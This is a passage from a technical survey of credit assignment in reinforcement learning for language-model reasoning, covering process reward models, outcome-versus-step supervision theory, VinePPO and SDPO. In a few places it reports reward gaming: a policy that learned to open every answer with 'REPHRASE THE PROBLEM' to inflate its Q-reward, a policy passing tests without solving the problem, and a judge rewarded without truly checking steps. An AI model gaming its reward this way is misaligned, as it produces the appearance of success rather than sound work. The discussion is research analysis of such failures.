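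PRIME can improve training even though its PRM is a poor error detector. On ProcessBench, a PRM that gives low scores to every line of a hard problem will report an error in line 1 and fail. The same bias does less harm in PRIME, which subtracts the average token reward of other attempts at the same problem as a baseline. The policy update also averages over hundreds of attempts. Much of the benefit may come from the score for the whole attempt, which doesn't depend on locating the error.

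The reverse also happens. The PRM in the VPPO study located errors well but made training worse when its average score became part of the reward. A PRM's ability to find errors therefore seems partly separate from its usefulness in training. The evidence is indirect, since the Qwen team tested EurusPRM and not the PRM that PRIME keeps updating, and that PRM might do better or worse on ProcessBench.

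According to a theoretical analysis cited in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), implicit token rewards can fit the training data as well as ordinary PRMs but often generalise poorly. If so, updating matters more for an implicit PRM than for other kinds. In PRIME, the PRM scores only attempts very similar to those it has just learned from, while on ProcessBench it has to judge solutions by twelve other models.

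### Better step verdicts from the same labels

Several later methods use outcome labels to train PRMs that can find errors. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts by copying the outcome to every step. This would label all five lines of the fraction attempt wrong, although the first three are correct.

To cope with these false labels, FreePRM predicts three probabilities for each step: *right*, *wrong* and a *buffer* for uncertainty. When a step is labeled wrong, training only requires *wrong* and *buffer* to add up to nearly 1. The model can therefore put the step "call the numerator x" in the buffer instead of marking it as an error. Because the model could also put all the probability in the buffer, training counts the buffer only at random. The last step gets no buffer and counts three times as much in the main ablation, because it is more closely tied to the outcome.

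Jia and colleagues' method, LCA, assumes that an attempt succeeds only if every step is right. The PRM estimates for each point *t* the probability *p*ₜ that the attempt already contains an error. Training compares the outcome with a weighted average of these estimates:

error probability of the attempt = sum of *w*ₜ*p*ₜ, where *w*ₜ = exp(*p*ₜ/α) / sum of exp(*p*ⱼ/α) over all points *j*

Suppose the error estimates for the fraction attempt are 0.05 after each of the first three lines and 0.9 after each of the last two. With α = 0.1, the attempt's error probability is 0.90, and almost all the weight is on the last two lines. With α = 1, the error probability is 0.57, and each correct line still has a weight of 0.13. Training on the wrong answer then also raises the error estimates for the correct lines.

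Jia and colleagues found that using only the highest estimate turned the PRM into an ORM, which is a reason not to make α very small, even though that would seem best. The last point includes the whole attempt, so the model could predict the outcome from that point alone and ignore every earlier line. They chose α = 1 using the MATH part of ProcessBench.

The table compares PRMs built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first four learned from the Math-Shepherd dataset, but only the first used its step labels.

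| Training signal | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Rollout step labels | 28.9 |
| Outcomes, implicit PRM | 32.5 |
| Outcomes, LCA | 40.2 |
| Outcomes, FreePRM | 53.0 |
| Human step labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that LCA still trails PRMs trained on human labels. They also leave FreePRM out of their comparison, although its reported score is much higher. That score may be partly luck, since FreePRM scored 49.1 with 20 per cent of the data, 41.7 with 40 per cent, 46.4 with 80 per cent and 53.0 with all of it.

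### Learning to check by judging the outcome

Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, trains a judge that reads an attempt, writes an analysis, labels each step and predicts whether the whole attempt is right. The judge gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, so the step labels never affect the reward directly. GRPO then gives the same credit to everything the judge wrote.

With only 3,200 outcome-labelled attempts, this raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. A similar model without extended reasoning went from 63.8 to 77.7. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM scores 78.3, and OpenAI's o1-mini scores 87.9.

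Training improved the second model much more when it wrote an analysis. When Fan and colleagues had it give its labels without one, its score started at 47.5 and rose by only 0.7 points with training, compared with 13.9 points when it wrote an analysis. The outcome labels seem to strengthen checking skills the model already had, which would also explain why so few labels were enough.

Fan and colleagues give a theoretical lower limit on how much the analysis must reveal about the steps:

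information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before the analysis − uncertainty due to wrong predictions − uncertainty about the outcome once the steps are known

The limit is high when the outcome is hard to guess at a glance, the judge predicts it well, and correct steps nearly guarantee success. If any of these conditions fails, the judge can get its reward without checking the steps properly. For example, a judge that marks line 2 of the fraction attempt as the error and then predicts failure gets the same reward as one that marks line 4.

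Something similar happened with an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its outcome predictions improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to recognise wrong solutions without finding the errors in them. On agent tasks, where an attempt can fail because the agent never took a necessary step, TIPS improved error location by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average.

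A better error detector also isn't necessarily much better at choosing answers. The reasoning model gained 24.9 points on ProcessBench, but its best-of-8 accuracy rose only from 72.8 to 73.3. Using TIPS as a reward in a method like PRIME would also take a lot of compute. The model without extended reasoning averaged about 1,800 tokens per analysis, so judging PRIME's 1,024 attempts would take almost two million tokens per round.

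### What updating cannot repair

Updating the PRM trains it on the policy's latest attempts, but the labels still record only whether each attempt succeeded. Suppose the policy makes two mistakes that cancel and reaches the correct answer, 14. PRIME labels the attempt a success and makes both mistakes more probable under the reward model. If the policy repeats the mistakes, later updates reinforce them. The same would happen if the policy learned to pass a coding problem's tests without solving the problem.

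Jia and colleagues replaced the step labels in PRM800K with a single label for each solution, which recorded whether annotators had found any error in it. A PRM trained with LCA on these labels nearly matched one trained on the step labels, though this needed a smaller α of 0.2, and other values did worse. Much of LCA's usual disadvantage may therefore come from the false labels produced by using the final answer as a stand-in for sound reasoning. Updating the PRM more often would not fix these labels, because someone has to read the reasoning to produce better ones.

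Like GRPO, PRIME learns nothing from problems that the policy never solves. Its filter discards them, and even without the filter, if all four attempts at a problem failed, there would be no successful attempt to compare them with.

PRIME also needs an outcome that a program can check. Cui and colleagues collected about 457,000 maths problems for training and removed the proof questions because their answers were too difficult to verify.

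## Mathematical results on how much step labels help

PRIME and the related methods derive step scores from outcomes alone. Theorists have studied how many more attempts a learner with unlimited computing power needs if it sees only how each attempt ended. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard assumptions, the number of extra attempts grows only polynomially with the number of steps. Two works from 2026 give results that favour step labels, and in one of them the extra data needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially.

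### Learning from the total

In the main theorem, every attempt has H steps, each with a reward, and the rewards add up to between 0 and 1. The learner receives every reward under process supervision but only their total under outcome supervision. One fixed policy produced all the recorded attempts, and the learner can't generate more.

Suppose a lock has six wheels of ten digits each, and every correct digit earns a reward of 1/6. A learner has a record of random tries. If the record shows which digits were correct, about fifty tries are usually enough to find the code. If it shows only the total rewards, the learner can compare the average total for tries with a 7 on the second wheel to the average for the rest. If 7 is correct, the first average will be higher by about 1/6, which is easy to detect with a few hundred tries.

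Jia, Rakhlin and Xie do the same thing in general. From a set of candidate reward functions, they pick the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. They then treat the fitted rewards as if they were real step feedback and run any standard algorithm on them. The fitted rewards misjudge a policy's expected total by at most

constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(K/δ) / N)

Here N is the number of recorded attempts, K is the number of candidate reward functions (which must include the true one), δ is the chance that the bound fails, and C measures coverage, which is explained below.

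For a given accuracy, N therefore has to grow with H³, which is 8,000 at 20 steps and 1,000,000 at 100 steps. Theorists still regard this as good news because the alternative was exponential growth, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. The cubic growth is also an upper bound, so the N actually needed may be much smaller. But "no harder up to polynomial factors" still allows a difference large enough to decide whether a real training run is affordable.

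### Coverage

The number C is the largest value, over all states and actions, of how often the policy under evaluation takes that action in that state divided by how often the policy that produced the data does.

On the lock, a random try has the right digit on a given wheel one time in ten, and a policy that knows the code has it every time, so C is 10. The same ratio for whole tries is a million, because only one random try in a million has all six digits right. The theorem's main achievement is that it needs only the per-wheel ratio.

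This works because each wheel has its own reward. With an ordinary lock, there is no reward until all six digits are right, so the state has to include the digits already dialled, and C rises to a million too. The same problem arises with language models, because the state is the whole text so far. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that when the actions are tokens, their measure of coverage is essentially the same as the one for whole attempts.

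Coverage can still be good on problems that the policy sometimes solves. If the policy solves the fraction problem six times in eight, a policy that wrote only those successful attempts, in the same proportions, would write each one 8/6 times as often, so C would be 1.33. If the original policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000, and if it never succeeds, C is infinite. The basic theorem requires good coverage of every policy the learner might choose, but a version for more cautious algorithms requires it only for the best policy.

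The theorem also defines step feedback narrowly, as the separate parts of the total reward. If the outcome is a check of the final answer, every step before the last has a reward of 0, and showing the learner these zeros adds nothing. But a human label on the line 5x = 6x − 7 adds information that is not in the reward. Similarly, if an ordinary lock clicked for each correct digit, ten tries would reveal the code, while finding it without the clicks would take about 500,000 tries on average. The theorem does not rule out this kind of gain.

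### Why totals can be enough

When rewards are fitted to totals, the errors might cancel. The fitted reward could be too high at one step and too low at a later one, and still match every recorded total. A new policy that took only the first of these steps would then look better than it is.

The proof shows that this can't happen among states that appear often in the data. Suppose many attempts reach the same state by different routes and leave it in different ways. What happens after the state doesn't depend on the route to it, so the errors before and after it vary independently and their variances add up. If the total error is always close to zero, neither part can vary much, so the error before the state must be close to some constant *c* on every route, and the error after it must be close to −*c*.

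If two successive states have constants *c*₁ and *c*₂, the error of the step between them is close to *c*₂ − *c*₁. These differences cancel along any route through such states, as the intermediate values did in the worked example. The fitted rewards therefore give nearly the right total even for a policy that combines parts of different recorded attempts. The argument fails for rarely visited states, but the new policy can visit those at most C times as often as the data policy did.

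The fitted rewards may still be wrong about individual steps. For example, they could penalize whichever line follows line 4 of the fraction attempt instead of line 4 itself, and every total would stay the same. The best policy would also stay the same, but the rewards would put the error in the wrong place on a test such as ProcessBench.

### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

An older result describes these harmless changes exactly. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell considered extra step rewards of the form

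F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. The *potential* Φ can be any function of the state, and γ is a discount on later rewards, equal to 1 if they count in full. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(start). That is the same for every attempt at a problem, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse: if extra step rewards don't have this form, there is some environment in which they change the best policy.

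A bonus of 0.1 for every correct line does not have this form, since padding the solution with correct lines raises the total reward. But developers sometimes want to change the best policy. For example, a developer who penalises bad reasoning behind right answers wants a policy that the answer check alone would not favour.

In their second main result, on rewards computed from rollouts, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that a developer can replace the original reward with the advantage function of any policy, even a weak one, without changing the best policy. For a language model, this is a case of the 1999 result, with the weak policy's value as the potential. As in the worked example, the advantages add up to the final reward minus a starting value that all attempts at the problem share, so total advantage ranks attempts as the outcome does. If the advantages are estimates, the possible loss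 grows with H and with the square root of the coverage number.

Exact advantages therefore can't lead to a better final policy than the outcome reward could. They can only make a good policy easier to find. The theorem does not address whether they do, but experiments with advantage rewards have tested this.

The result is different for the Q-function, which gives the chance of success after a step without subtracting the chance before it. Soft Monte Carlo labels estimate it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that on some problem, the policy with the highest total Q earns at least 1/3 less than the best policy. The loss is exactly 1/3 in a simple invented example where the first step is a choice between A and B. After B, the reward is always 2/3. After A, the right second step earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The policy used to compute Q chooses B at the start, and after A it always takes a wrong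 second step.

| Route | Q of each step | Total Q | Total advantage | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the right step | 0, then 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| B, then any step | 2/3, then 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

B has the higher total Q, but A has the higher total advantage. Adding up values counts the same chance of success again at every step, so it rewards a policy for staying in a promising position. For example, the soft labels for the faulty fraction attempt add up to 2.63, while a correct two-line solution can get at most 2 because no label exceeds 1.

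Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that the widespread practice of using Q-values as rewards is theoretically incorrect. Their conclusion applies to training that adds up the Q-values, not to ranking finished attempts by their last score. They prove that one bad case exists, but don't show how often such cases occur in practice.

### How far back an outcome can be traced

*The Critical Horizon*, a preprint by Emadi (2026), reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about outcomes. Its model represents only the meaning of the solution so far, not its wording. Each later step makes a good earlier step harder to distinguish from a bad one, because some attempts recover from mistakes and others go wrong after a good start.

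Let Δ² measure the difference that a faulty step *t* makes immediately, and let η be the largest share of such a difference that survives one further step. Someone who sees only outcomes and wants to tell whether step *t* is faulty, with false alarms and misses adding up to at most ε, needs at least

(1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

attempts. Take Δ² = 0.1 and a step 100 steps before the end, and ignore the numerator, which is close to 1 for small ε. The minimum is then about 380,000 attempts if η is 0.9, but about 3 × 10¹⁶ if η is 0.7.

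A check partway through an attempt shortens the distance the signal has to travel. If η is the same at every step, spacing the checks evenly makes the hardest step as easy to judge as possible. With η at 0.7, checks after steps 25, 50 and 75 reduce the minimum number of attempts from 3 × 10¹⁶ to about 75,000. If η varies, Emadi recommends putting each check as late as the available number of attempts allows, which brings the checks closer together where blurring is strongest. A few well-placed labels might therefore give much of the benefit of a hundred. But the number of checks must grow almost in proportion to the attempt's length H, at least as fast as H/log H, to keep the number of attempts needed from growing exponentially.

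The lower bound follows from standard inequalities about information loss and hypothesis testing, so it is sound if the assumptions hold. It is much less clear whether they hold for language models. The decay matched the formula almost perfectly in simulations, but the simulated processes were designed to satisfy the assumptions. Emadi also ran tests with a language model on GSM8K, but these tested other predictions, and estimating η from data was left to future work. If most mistakes in a proof or calculation persist to the end, η is close to 1 and outcomes remain informative about early steps.

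Emadi also argues that sampling more rollouts from the same point soon stops helping, because their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, even 500 rollouts would give only as much information as five independent ones. This is too pessimistic about estimating the value of a particular step. Once the opening is fixed, a language model can sample each continuation independently, so 500 rollouts give 500 independent outcomes. The correlation matters when a developer uses rollouts from a few openings to draw conclusions about many.

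Emadi tries to reconcile the bound with the theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie by saying that coverage gets exponentially worse with length when every step can fail. Coverage can worsen this way, but blurring doesn't require it. One condition Emadi gives for blurring is that every state can follow every other with at least some minimum probability, in which case every state appears regularly in the data.

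Both results can be true even then, because they concern different goals. If an early mistake hardly changes the chance of success because later steps almost erase its effect, a learner can find a nearly optimal policy without detecting the mistake. Detecting it still matters to someone who wants the reasoning itself to be correct. It may also matter later in training, because a weak policy can fail to use a good early step that a stronger one would use.

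### The claim of 6.7 times fewer examples

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, compares outcome labels with step labels for training a verifier to judge whether a chain of *n* steps reaches the right answer. According to the thesis, the verifier needs about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples if it learns from outcome labels instead of step labels. The factor is 6.7 at 20 steps and 21.7 at 100.

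The result requires *chain non-redundancy*, which means that at least two of the models being considered produce the same distribution of final answers through different reasoning. Almost any realistic collection of models satisfies this condition. If it fails, the two kinds of labels are equally efficient up to a constant factor. Guo points out that the result is compatible with the theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, because *n*/ln *n* grows more slowly than *n* and is therefore within a polynomial factor. The two results also concern different tasks, training a verifier and finding a policy.

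The derivation is less convincing. For T training examples, the theorem states these two bounds on the verifier's error, where *d* measures the complexity of the models:

error with step labels ≤ *d* × *n* × ln(T/*n*) / T

error with outcomes only ≥ *d* × *n* × ln(T) / T

The proof sketch combines the two stated bounds to obtain the factor *n*/ln *n*, but the ratio of the bounds is ln(T)/ln(T/*n*). With *n* = 20 steps and T = 10,000 examples, this ratio is only about 1.5, while *n*/ln *n* is about 6.7. The stated bounds therefore support only a small advantage for step labels.

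Guo also acknowledges that *d* may be around a billion for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which makes the bounds meaningless at practical amounts of data. The support for the formula therefore comes from an experiment with MATH problems. Solutions had 14.3 steps on average, and the verifier needed 4.8 times fewer examples with step labels. The formula predicts 5.4, or about 4.1 after a correction for labelling errors. This is useful evidence that step labels can reduce the data needed, but the experiment covers only one average length, so it can't show how the saving grows with length.

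### When the gap becomes exponential

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that generates its own attempts as it learns. With good coverage, the paper's guarantee for outcome feedback requires about H times as many attempts as a standard guarantee for step rewards. The earlier method of fitting step rewards first, then relying on them, can fail in this setting because a wrong fit may keep the learner from generating the attempts that would correct it. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate rewards and values together.

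They also construct a family of two-step problems whose reward function depends on *d* unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as *d*² for a learner that sees both step rewards, but exponentially in *d* for one that sees only their sum. The separate rewards have a simple structure that lets the learner predict the rewards of actions it has never tried, and the sum hides this structure. Coverage must be exponentially poor in these problems, since otherwise their own guarantee for outcome feedback would make the problems easy to learn from the sum.

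For a language model, coverage is worst on problems that the policy almost never solves, so step labels could help most on those problems. Labels computed from the policy's own rollouts would not help much, though, because nearly all the rollouts would fail.

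## Progress rewards and VinePPO: scoring a step by how it changes the chance of success

The advantage of a step depends on which policy finishes the attempt. Setlur and colleagues (2024) measure how a step changes a second policy's chance of success, and train a verifier to predict the change. In VinePPO, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2024) instead measure the change for the policy being trained, using new rollouts in every round and no verifier. VinePPO therefore needs neither fixed labels nor a separate reward model, but it needs many rollouts.

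### Progress under a second policy

Setlur and colleagues call the policy in training the *base policy* and the one that finishes the attempts the *prover*. They give each step a credit of

credit = Q(base) + α × A(prover)

Q(base) is the base policy's chance of success after the step, and A(prover) is how much the step changes the prover's chance of success. The constant α sets the weight of the second term. In reinforcement learning, the outcome of the attempt serves as the estimate of Q(base). The prover has to differ from the base policy, because otherwise the second term would add nothing new on average.

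*Beam search* gives the clearest case for scoring steps by the prover's advantage instead of its chance of success. The policy writes several possible next steps for each partial solution, and the search keeps only the best-scoring ones. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. Ranking steps by Q alone, which is the chance of success after the step, keeps the first and drops the second.

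In reinforcement learning, using the prover's Q as a reward ruined the policy, which learned to start every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The prover could often solve the problem from there, so the line had a high Q even though it contributed nothing. One such answer gave the number of ways to choose 4 people from 25 as 104,005 (it is 12,650). The line's advantage is close to zero, because the prover's chances are about the same before and after it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that summed Q-values can favour a worse policy, and this failure looks like a practical case.

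### Provers that are too weak or too strong

The value after every line is 0 for a prover that never solves the fraction problem and 1 for a prover that always repairs the mistake, so line 4 has an advantage of zero with either prover.

Setlur and colleagues get provers of intermediate strength by giving the base policy K tries from each point and counting a success if any try is right. If the base policy succeeds with probability *q*, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴷ. The table applies the formula to line 4 and to an invented example in which a good step in a hard problem raises the base policy's chance of success from 2 to 6 per cent.

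| K | Advantage of the good step (2% to 6%) | Advantage of line 4 (7/8 to 1/8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.04 | −0.75 |
| 4 | +0.14 | −0.59 |
| 32 | +0.39 | −0.01 |
| 256 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

No single K suits both problems, because a larger K makes progress on hard problems easier to see, up to a point, but hides mistakes on easy ones. With K = 32, nearly all the blame for the fraction error moves to line 5, as it did with Math-Shepherd's hard labels.

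Setlur and colleagues also present a theorem about good provers. It says that each update improves the base policy more if the prover's advantages vary widely among the steps the policy might take, provided they don't conflict too much with the policy's own advantages. But the proof seems to reverse a sign, and the result can't hold as stated. If the base policy has practically no chance of success after any step, one small update can't noticeably raise its success rate, however sharply the prover tells the steps apart. A direct calculation for α = 1 gives

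gain from one small update ≈ learning rate × average of [A(base)² + A(base) × A(prover)]

The first term is the gain from the outcome reward alone. The prover adds to this gain immediately only if its advantages tend to agree with the base policy's. It may still help later by making the policy write good steps more often before the policy has learned to complete a solution from them.

The team tested this on a toy task, using almost exact advantages. A small network had to write a hidden sequence of five tokens somewhere in a string of ten. With a prover of medium strength, it succeeded every time after 350 rounds, while it learned little from the outcome reward alone. Much weaker and much stronger provers did not help.

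### Results with a trained verifier

For real mathematics, Setlur and colleagues trained a *process advantage verifier*, or PAV. They collected over 300,000 partial solutions for each base policy, estimated the chance of success from each with 20 rollouts, and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to predict it. A step's advantage is the change in the predicted chance of success from before the step to after it. A PAV is therefore still a separate model trained on a fixed set of labels, although the labels measure something different.

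The search experiments tested Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, using best-of-4 provers. Beam search with PAVs was 8 to 10 per cent more accurate than letting an ORM choose among complete solutions. The paper reports a 1.5 to 5 times gain in computational efficiency in its abstract, but 5 to 10 times in its results section. Part of the gain comes from searching step by step, which the ORM baseline did not do. Beam search with only Q(base) is a better baseline, and using PAVs made search eight times as efficient by comparison.

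Provers of medium strength worked best here too. A best-of-4 prover beat best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers, and the 27-billion-parameter policy did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself.

In reinforcement learning, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies trained with PAV rewards were more than 7 per cent more accurate than those trained with outcome rewards alone (the figure in the abstract is more than 6). They needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples to match the accuracy of the outcome-reward policies. The PAV-trained policies also solved many more of the problems that the original models had failed in 256 attempts. The best prover for both policy sizes was the original 2-billion-parameter model, even though both policies soon outperformed it.

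These runs kept the PAV fixed and limited answers to 512 tokens. They weighted the PAV's scores heavily, with α at 5 for the smaller policy and 3 for the larger, so errors in the PAV could have a large effect. The reported gains suggest that the PAV remained useful, but a longer run might expose weaknesses like those of the fixed PRMs described earlier. Setlur and colleagues point out that a developer could avoid errors in the verifier by sampling rollouts from the prover during training.

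### Fresh rollouts from the current policy

VinePPO does this with the current policy as its own prover. In each round, the policy writes eight attempts at each of 64 problems. VinePPO then returns to the start of every step, samples nine rollouts from there, and computes values and advantages as in the worked example. It weights every token in a step by that step's advantage, and the rest of the training follows PPO. VinePPO uses the extra rollouts only to measure values, not for training.

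In one published example, the problem is to find g(4), given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. This requires finding the x for which f(x) = 4. The model instead wrote a line about finding f(4), and VinePPO gave that line an advantage of −0.6 and every other line 0.

Setlur and colleagues treat VinePPO as a special case of their method and argue that it should gain much less, because the policy's own advantages leave the average update unchanged. But they assume exact advantages, so their argument omits VinePPO's main benefit, which is less noise. An outcome reward estimates a step's effect from one ending, while VinePPO uses the average of nine. If the chance of success after the step is one half, the result of one ending has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.17 for the average of nine. Neither team tested the two methods against each other.

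### How well the value network ranks steps

Ordinary PPO gets its values from a trained network. To test that network, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and estimated the true value of each with 256 rollouts. For most of training, the network gave the best step the highest value little more often than the one time in five expected by chance. VinePPO's estimates identified the best step with high accuracy throughout.

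The network looked adequately trained by the usual measure, explaining 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in the true values. This may be because distinguishing easy problems from hard ones accounts for much of that variance. But credit assignment depends on small differences between steps in the same problem, and the network's errors grew towards the end of an attempt. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect it had memorised common openings and could not generalise to the more varied text that follows.

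PPO can still train with such a value network. In the setting that worked best here, a token's weight is the final reward minus the value predicted just before it. A wrong prediction makes the update noisier but doesn't change its average direction. PPO then gains little over methods that give every token the same weight, which may be why GRPO does so well without a value network.

*TPPO* (2026) keeps the network and tries to improve it by checking its predictions against rollouts from a few points along an attempt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) predicts the value from the policy's internal activations, which adds almost no computation because the policy has already produced them. Both approaches need fewer rollouts but again depend on a learned prediction.

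### Accuracy and computing time

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion, on GSM8K and on MATH. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in all four cases, ahead of PPO, GRPO and three other methods, and its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset. Every method trained on the same number of attempts, not counting VinePPO's extra rollouts. VinePPO also had the highest test accuracy at the same training accuracy, so it seemed to generalize better.

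The extra rollouts made each round much slower, as these average times on MATH show.

| Model | PPO, seconds per round | VinePPO, seconds per round | Rounds VinePPO saved in reaching PPO's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times fewer |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times fewer |

According to the paper, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger. The larger model's figure is consistent with the table, but the average times for the smaller model imply that VinePPO was about 1.9 times faster, not 3. VinePPO also saves memory, since PPO's value network needs another 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. These savings are relative to PPO, though, and GRPO has no value network either.

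### How noisy the values are

With *k* rollouts and a success rate of *p*, the standard error of a value is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *k*)

With eight rollouts at *p* = 0.5, the standard error is 0.18, which is larger than the advantage of 0.125 at step 2 of the fraction example. For that advantage to be twice its standard error, we would need about 76 rollouts before the step and 76 after it. An advantage of 0.02 near *p* = 0.5 would need about 5,000 at each point.

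An error in one value also affects two steps in opposite directions. If the value estimated between two lines is too low by chance, the first line looks harmful and the second looks helpful. This may have happened in another published example, where the task was to write (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction. The line that replaced 2 × 7 with 14 got an advantage of −0.3, and the next line, which put everything over 7, got +0.4, though both lines are correct and routine. If each value came from nine rollouts, differences of this size could easily be noise.

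Training can tolerate a lot of this noise because it averages over many attempts. RhoMath learned reasonably well with one rollout per point, better with three and best with nine. The extra rollouts even saved at least as much time overall as they took to generate.

Zhang warns that error can also arise because feeding the text back into a model does not restore the exact internal state it had when it first wrote that text. He cites evidence that this can add noise to token-level credit, and recommends measuring the noise by repeating supposedly identical branches.

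The bigger obstacle is the length of the attempts. Suppose an attempt has 23,000 tokens and 100 steps, and the rollouts from each step average half that length. Nine rollouts per step then add about 10 million tokens, or 450 times the length of the attempt. VinePPO's experiments stopped answers at 1,024 tokens. Rollouts are already the slowest part of training, taking from about 70 to over 90 per cent of the time in each round in measurements collected by *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026).

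One way to save time is to run the rollouts with something much faster than the model. *ProAct* (2026), which trains agents to play games, found that a 4-billion-parameter model took 3 to 6 seconds per move. It therefore estimates values with random play, which allows more than 1,000 rollouts in under 3 seconds in the puzzle game 2048. In Setlur and colleagues' terms, random play is a very weak prover. It can work in a game where random moves still score points, but random tokens won't solve the fraction problem.

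### Segments and trees

In mathematics, measuring values at fewer points takes less computation. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides an attempt into segments that needn't match its lines. For short attempts, a segment ends once it contains a fixed number of tokens to which the policy gave a low probability, because the chance of success is most likely to change at those tokens. In line 4, one might be the token where the policy chose between 7 and 14. The method can also apply the segment's advantage only to these low-probability tokens. On GSM8K, it scored 6 to 12 points higher than PPO and GRPO.

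For longer attempts, Guo and colleagues arrange the rollouts in a tree. Suppose the policy generates four openings and continues each in four ways, for 16 complete attempts. If 4, 3, 1 and 0 of their continuations succeed, the value at the start is 8/16 and the openings have advantages of +0.5, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.5. Each attempt helps estimate the values of both its opening and the starting point, and the policy generates each opening only once.

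The tree version beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points on MATH-500 with token limits of 2,000 and 4,000. Attempts at hard competition problems can be several times longer, and it is still unclear how well the method works on those.

*Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) tests credit assignment more cleanly. Both runs sampled attempts from a tree, but one gave each token a step advantage from the tree, while the other gave all tokens in an attempt the same GRPO-style weight. The step advantages led to more correct answers and more frequent tool use. The version with one weight per attempt still beat most of the other methods, so the tree may help even without finer credit.

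The drawback of sharing openings is that the attempts become less varied. *TreeAdv* (2026) divided a budget of 16 attempts per question into one, two or four trees. An instruction-tuned model did best with one tree, while a base model did best with four and stopped improving early with one. The base model probably needed more variety in how its attempts began.

Researchers have not settled where a tree should branch. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) describes earlier methods that branch where the policy is uncertain about the next token. This avoids wasting branches where the policy is certain and all the continuations would be the same. But a policy can also be uncertain about wording or format, and branches that differ only in those ways teach it nothing about the mathematics.

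### When all the rollouts succeed or all fail

If the rollouts from two neighbouring points all succeed or all fail, both points have the same value and the step between them has an advantage of zero. This problem is most common in the smallest trees. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) compares two attempts at each branching point, so the advantage can only be −1, 0 or 1, and it is 0 whenever both attempts succeed or both fail.

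When all the rollouts succeed, VinePPO leaves the steps in question unchanged. This does little harm, because the policy can already solve the problem from that point. Kazemnejad and colleagues think this is why, at a given accuracy, their policy had moved less from its starting model than PPO's had.

When all the rollouts fail, the estimates can hide progress. If a good opening raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the policy is ten times as likely to solve the problem. Yet there is about a 91 per cent chance that nine rollouts from before the opening and nine from after it would all fail. At a success rate of 1 per cent, a 95 per cent chance of at least one success requires about 300 rollouts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) therefore objects to giving every question the same number of rollouts, since easy questions get more than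 they need while hard ones produce no successes.

VinePPO can sometimes learn from a problem on which all eight original attempts failed, because it also starts rollouts partway through those attempts, and one of these may succeed. But if the policy can't finish the problem from any point it reaches, more rollouts won't help. A best-of-K prover won't help either, because any number of tries with no chance of success still gives a value of zero. A different model might finish from a good opening, and a person could still mark the lines of that opening as correct.

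## SDPO: the model as its own teacher after it has seen feedback

Even when the policy never solves a problem, its failed attempts often produce useful information. When a program crashes, for example, the test environment reports the type of error, the line number and the input that caused it. GRPO reduces this report to a reward of 0.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which turns feedback on an attempt into a signal for every token. The policy writes an attempt, SDPO adds the feedback to the prompt, and the same policy then recomputes the probability of each token in the attempt. A token that becomes much less probable with the feedback in the prompt was probably a mistake.

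*Distillation* means training one model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. In SDPO, the student is the policy without the feedback, and the *self-teacher* is the same policy given the feedback.

### The objective

For a problem *x*, feedback *f* and an attempt *y*, SDPO minimises

loss = sum over all positions *t* of KL( π(· | *x*, *y* before *t*) ‖ π(· | *x*, *f*, *y* before *t*) )

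Here KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p(*v*) log [p(*v*)/q(*v*)] over all possible next tokens *v*. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and larger the more they differ. Training adjusts the student's distribution and treats the self-teacher's as fixed, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

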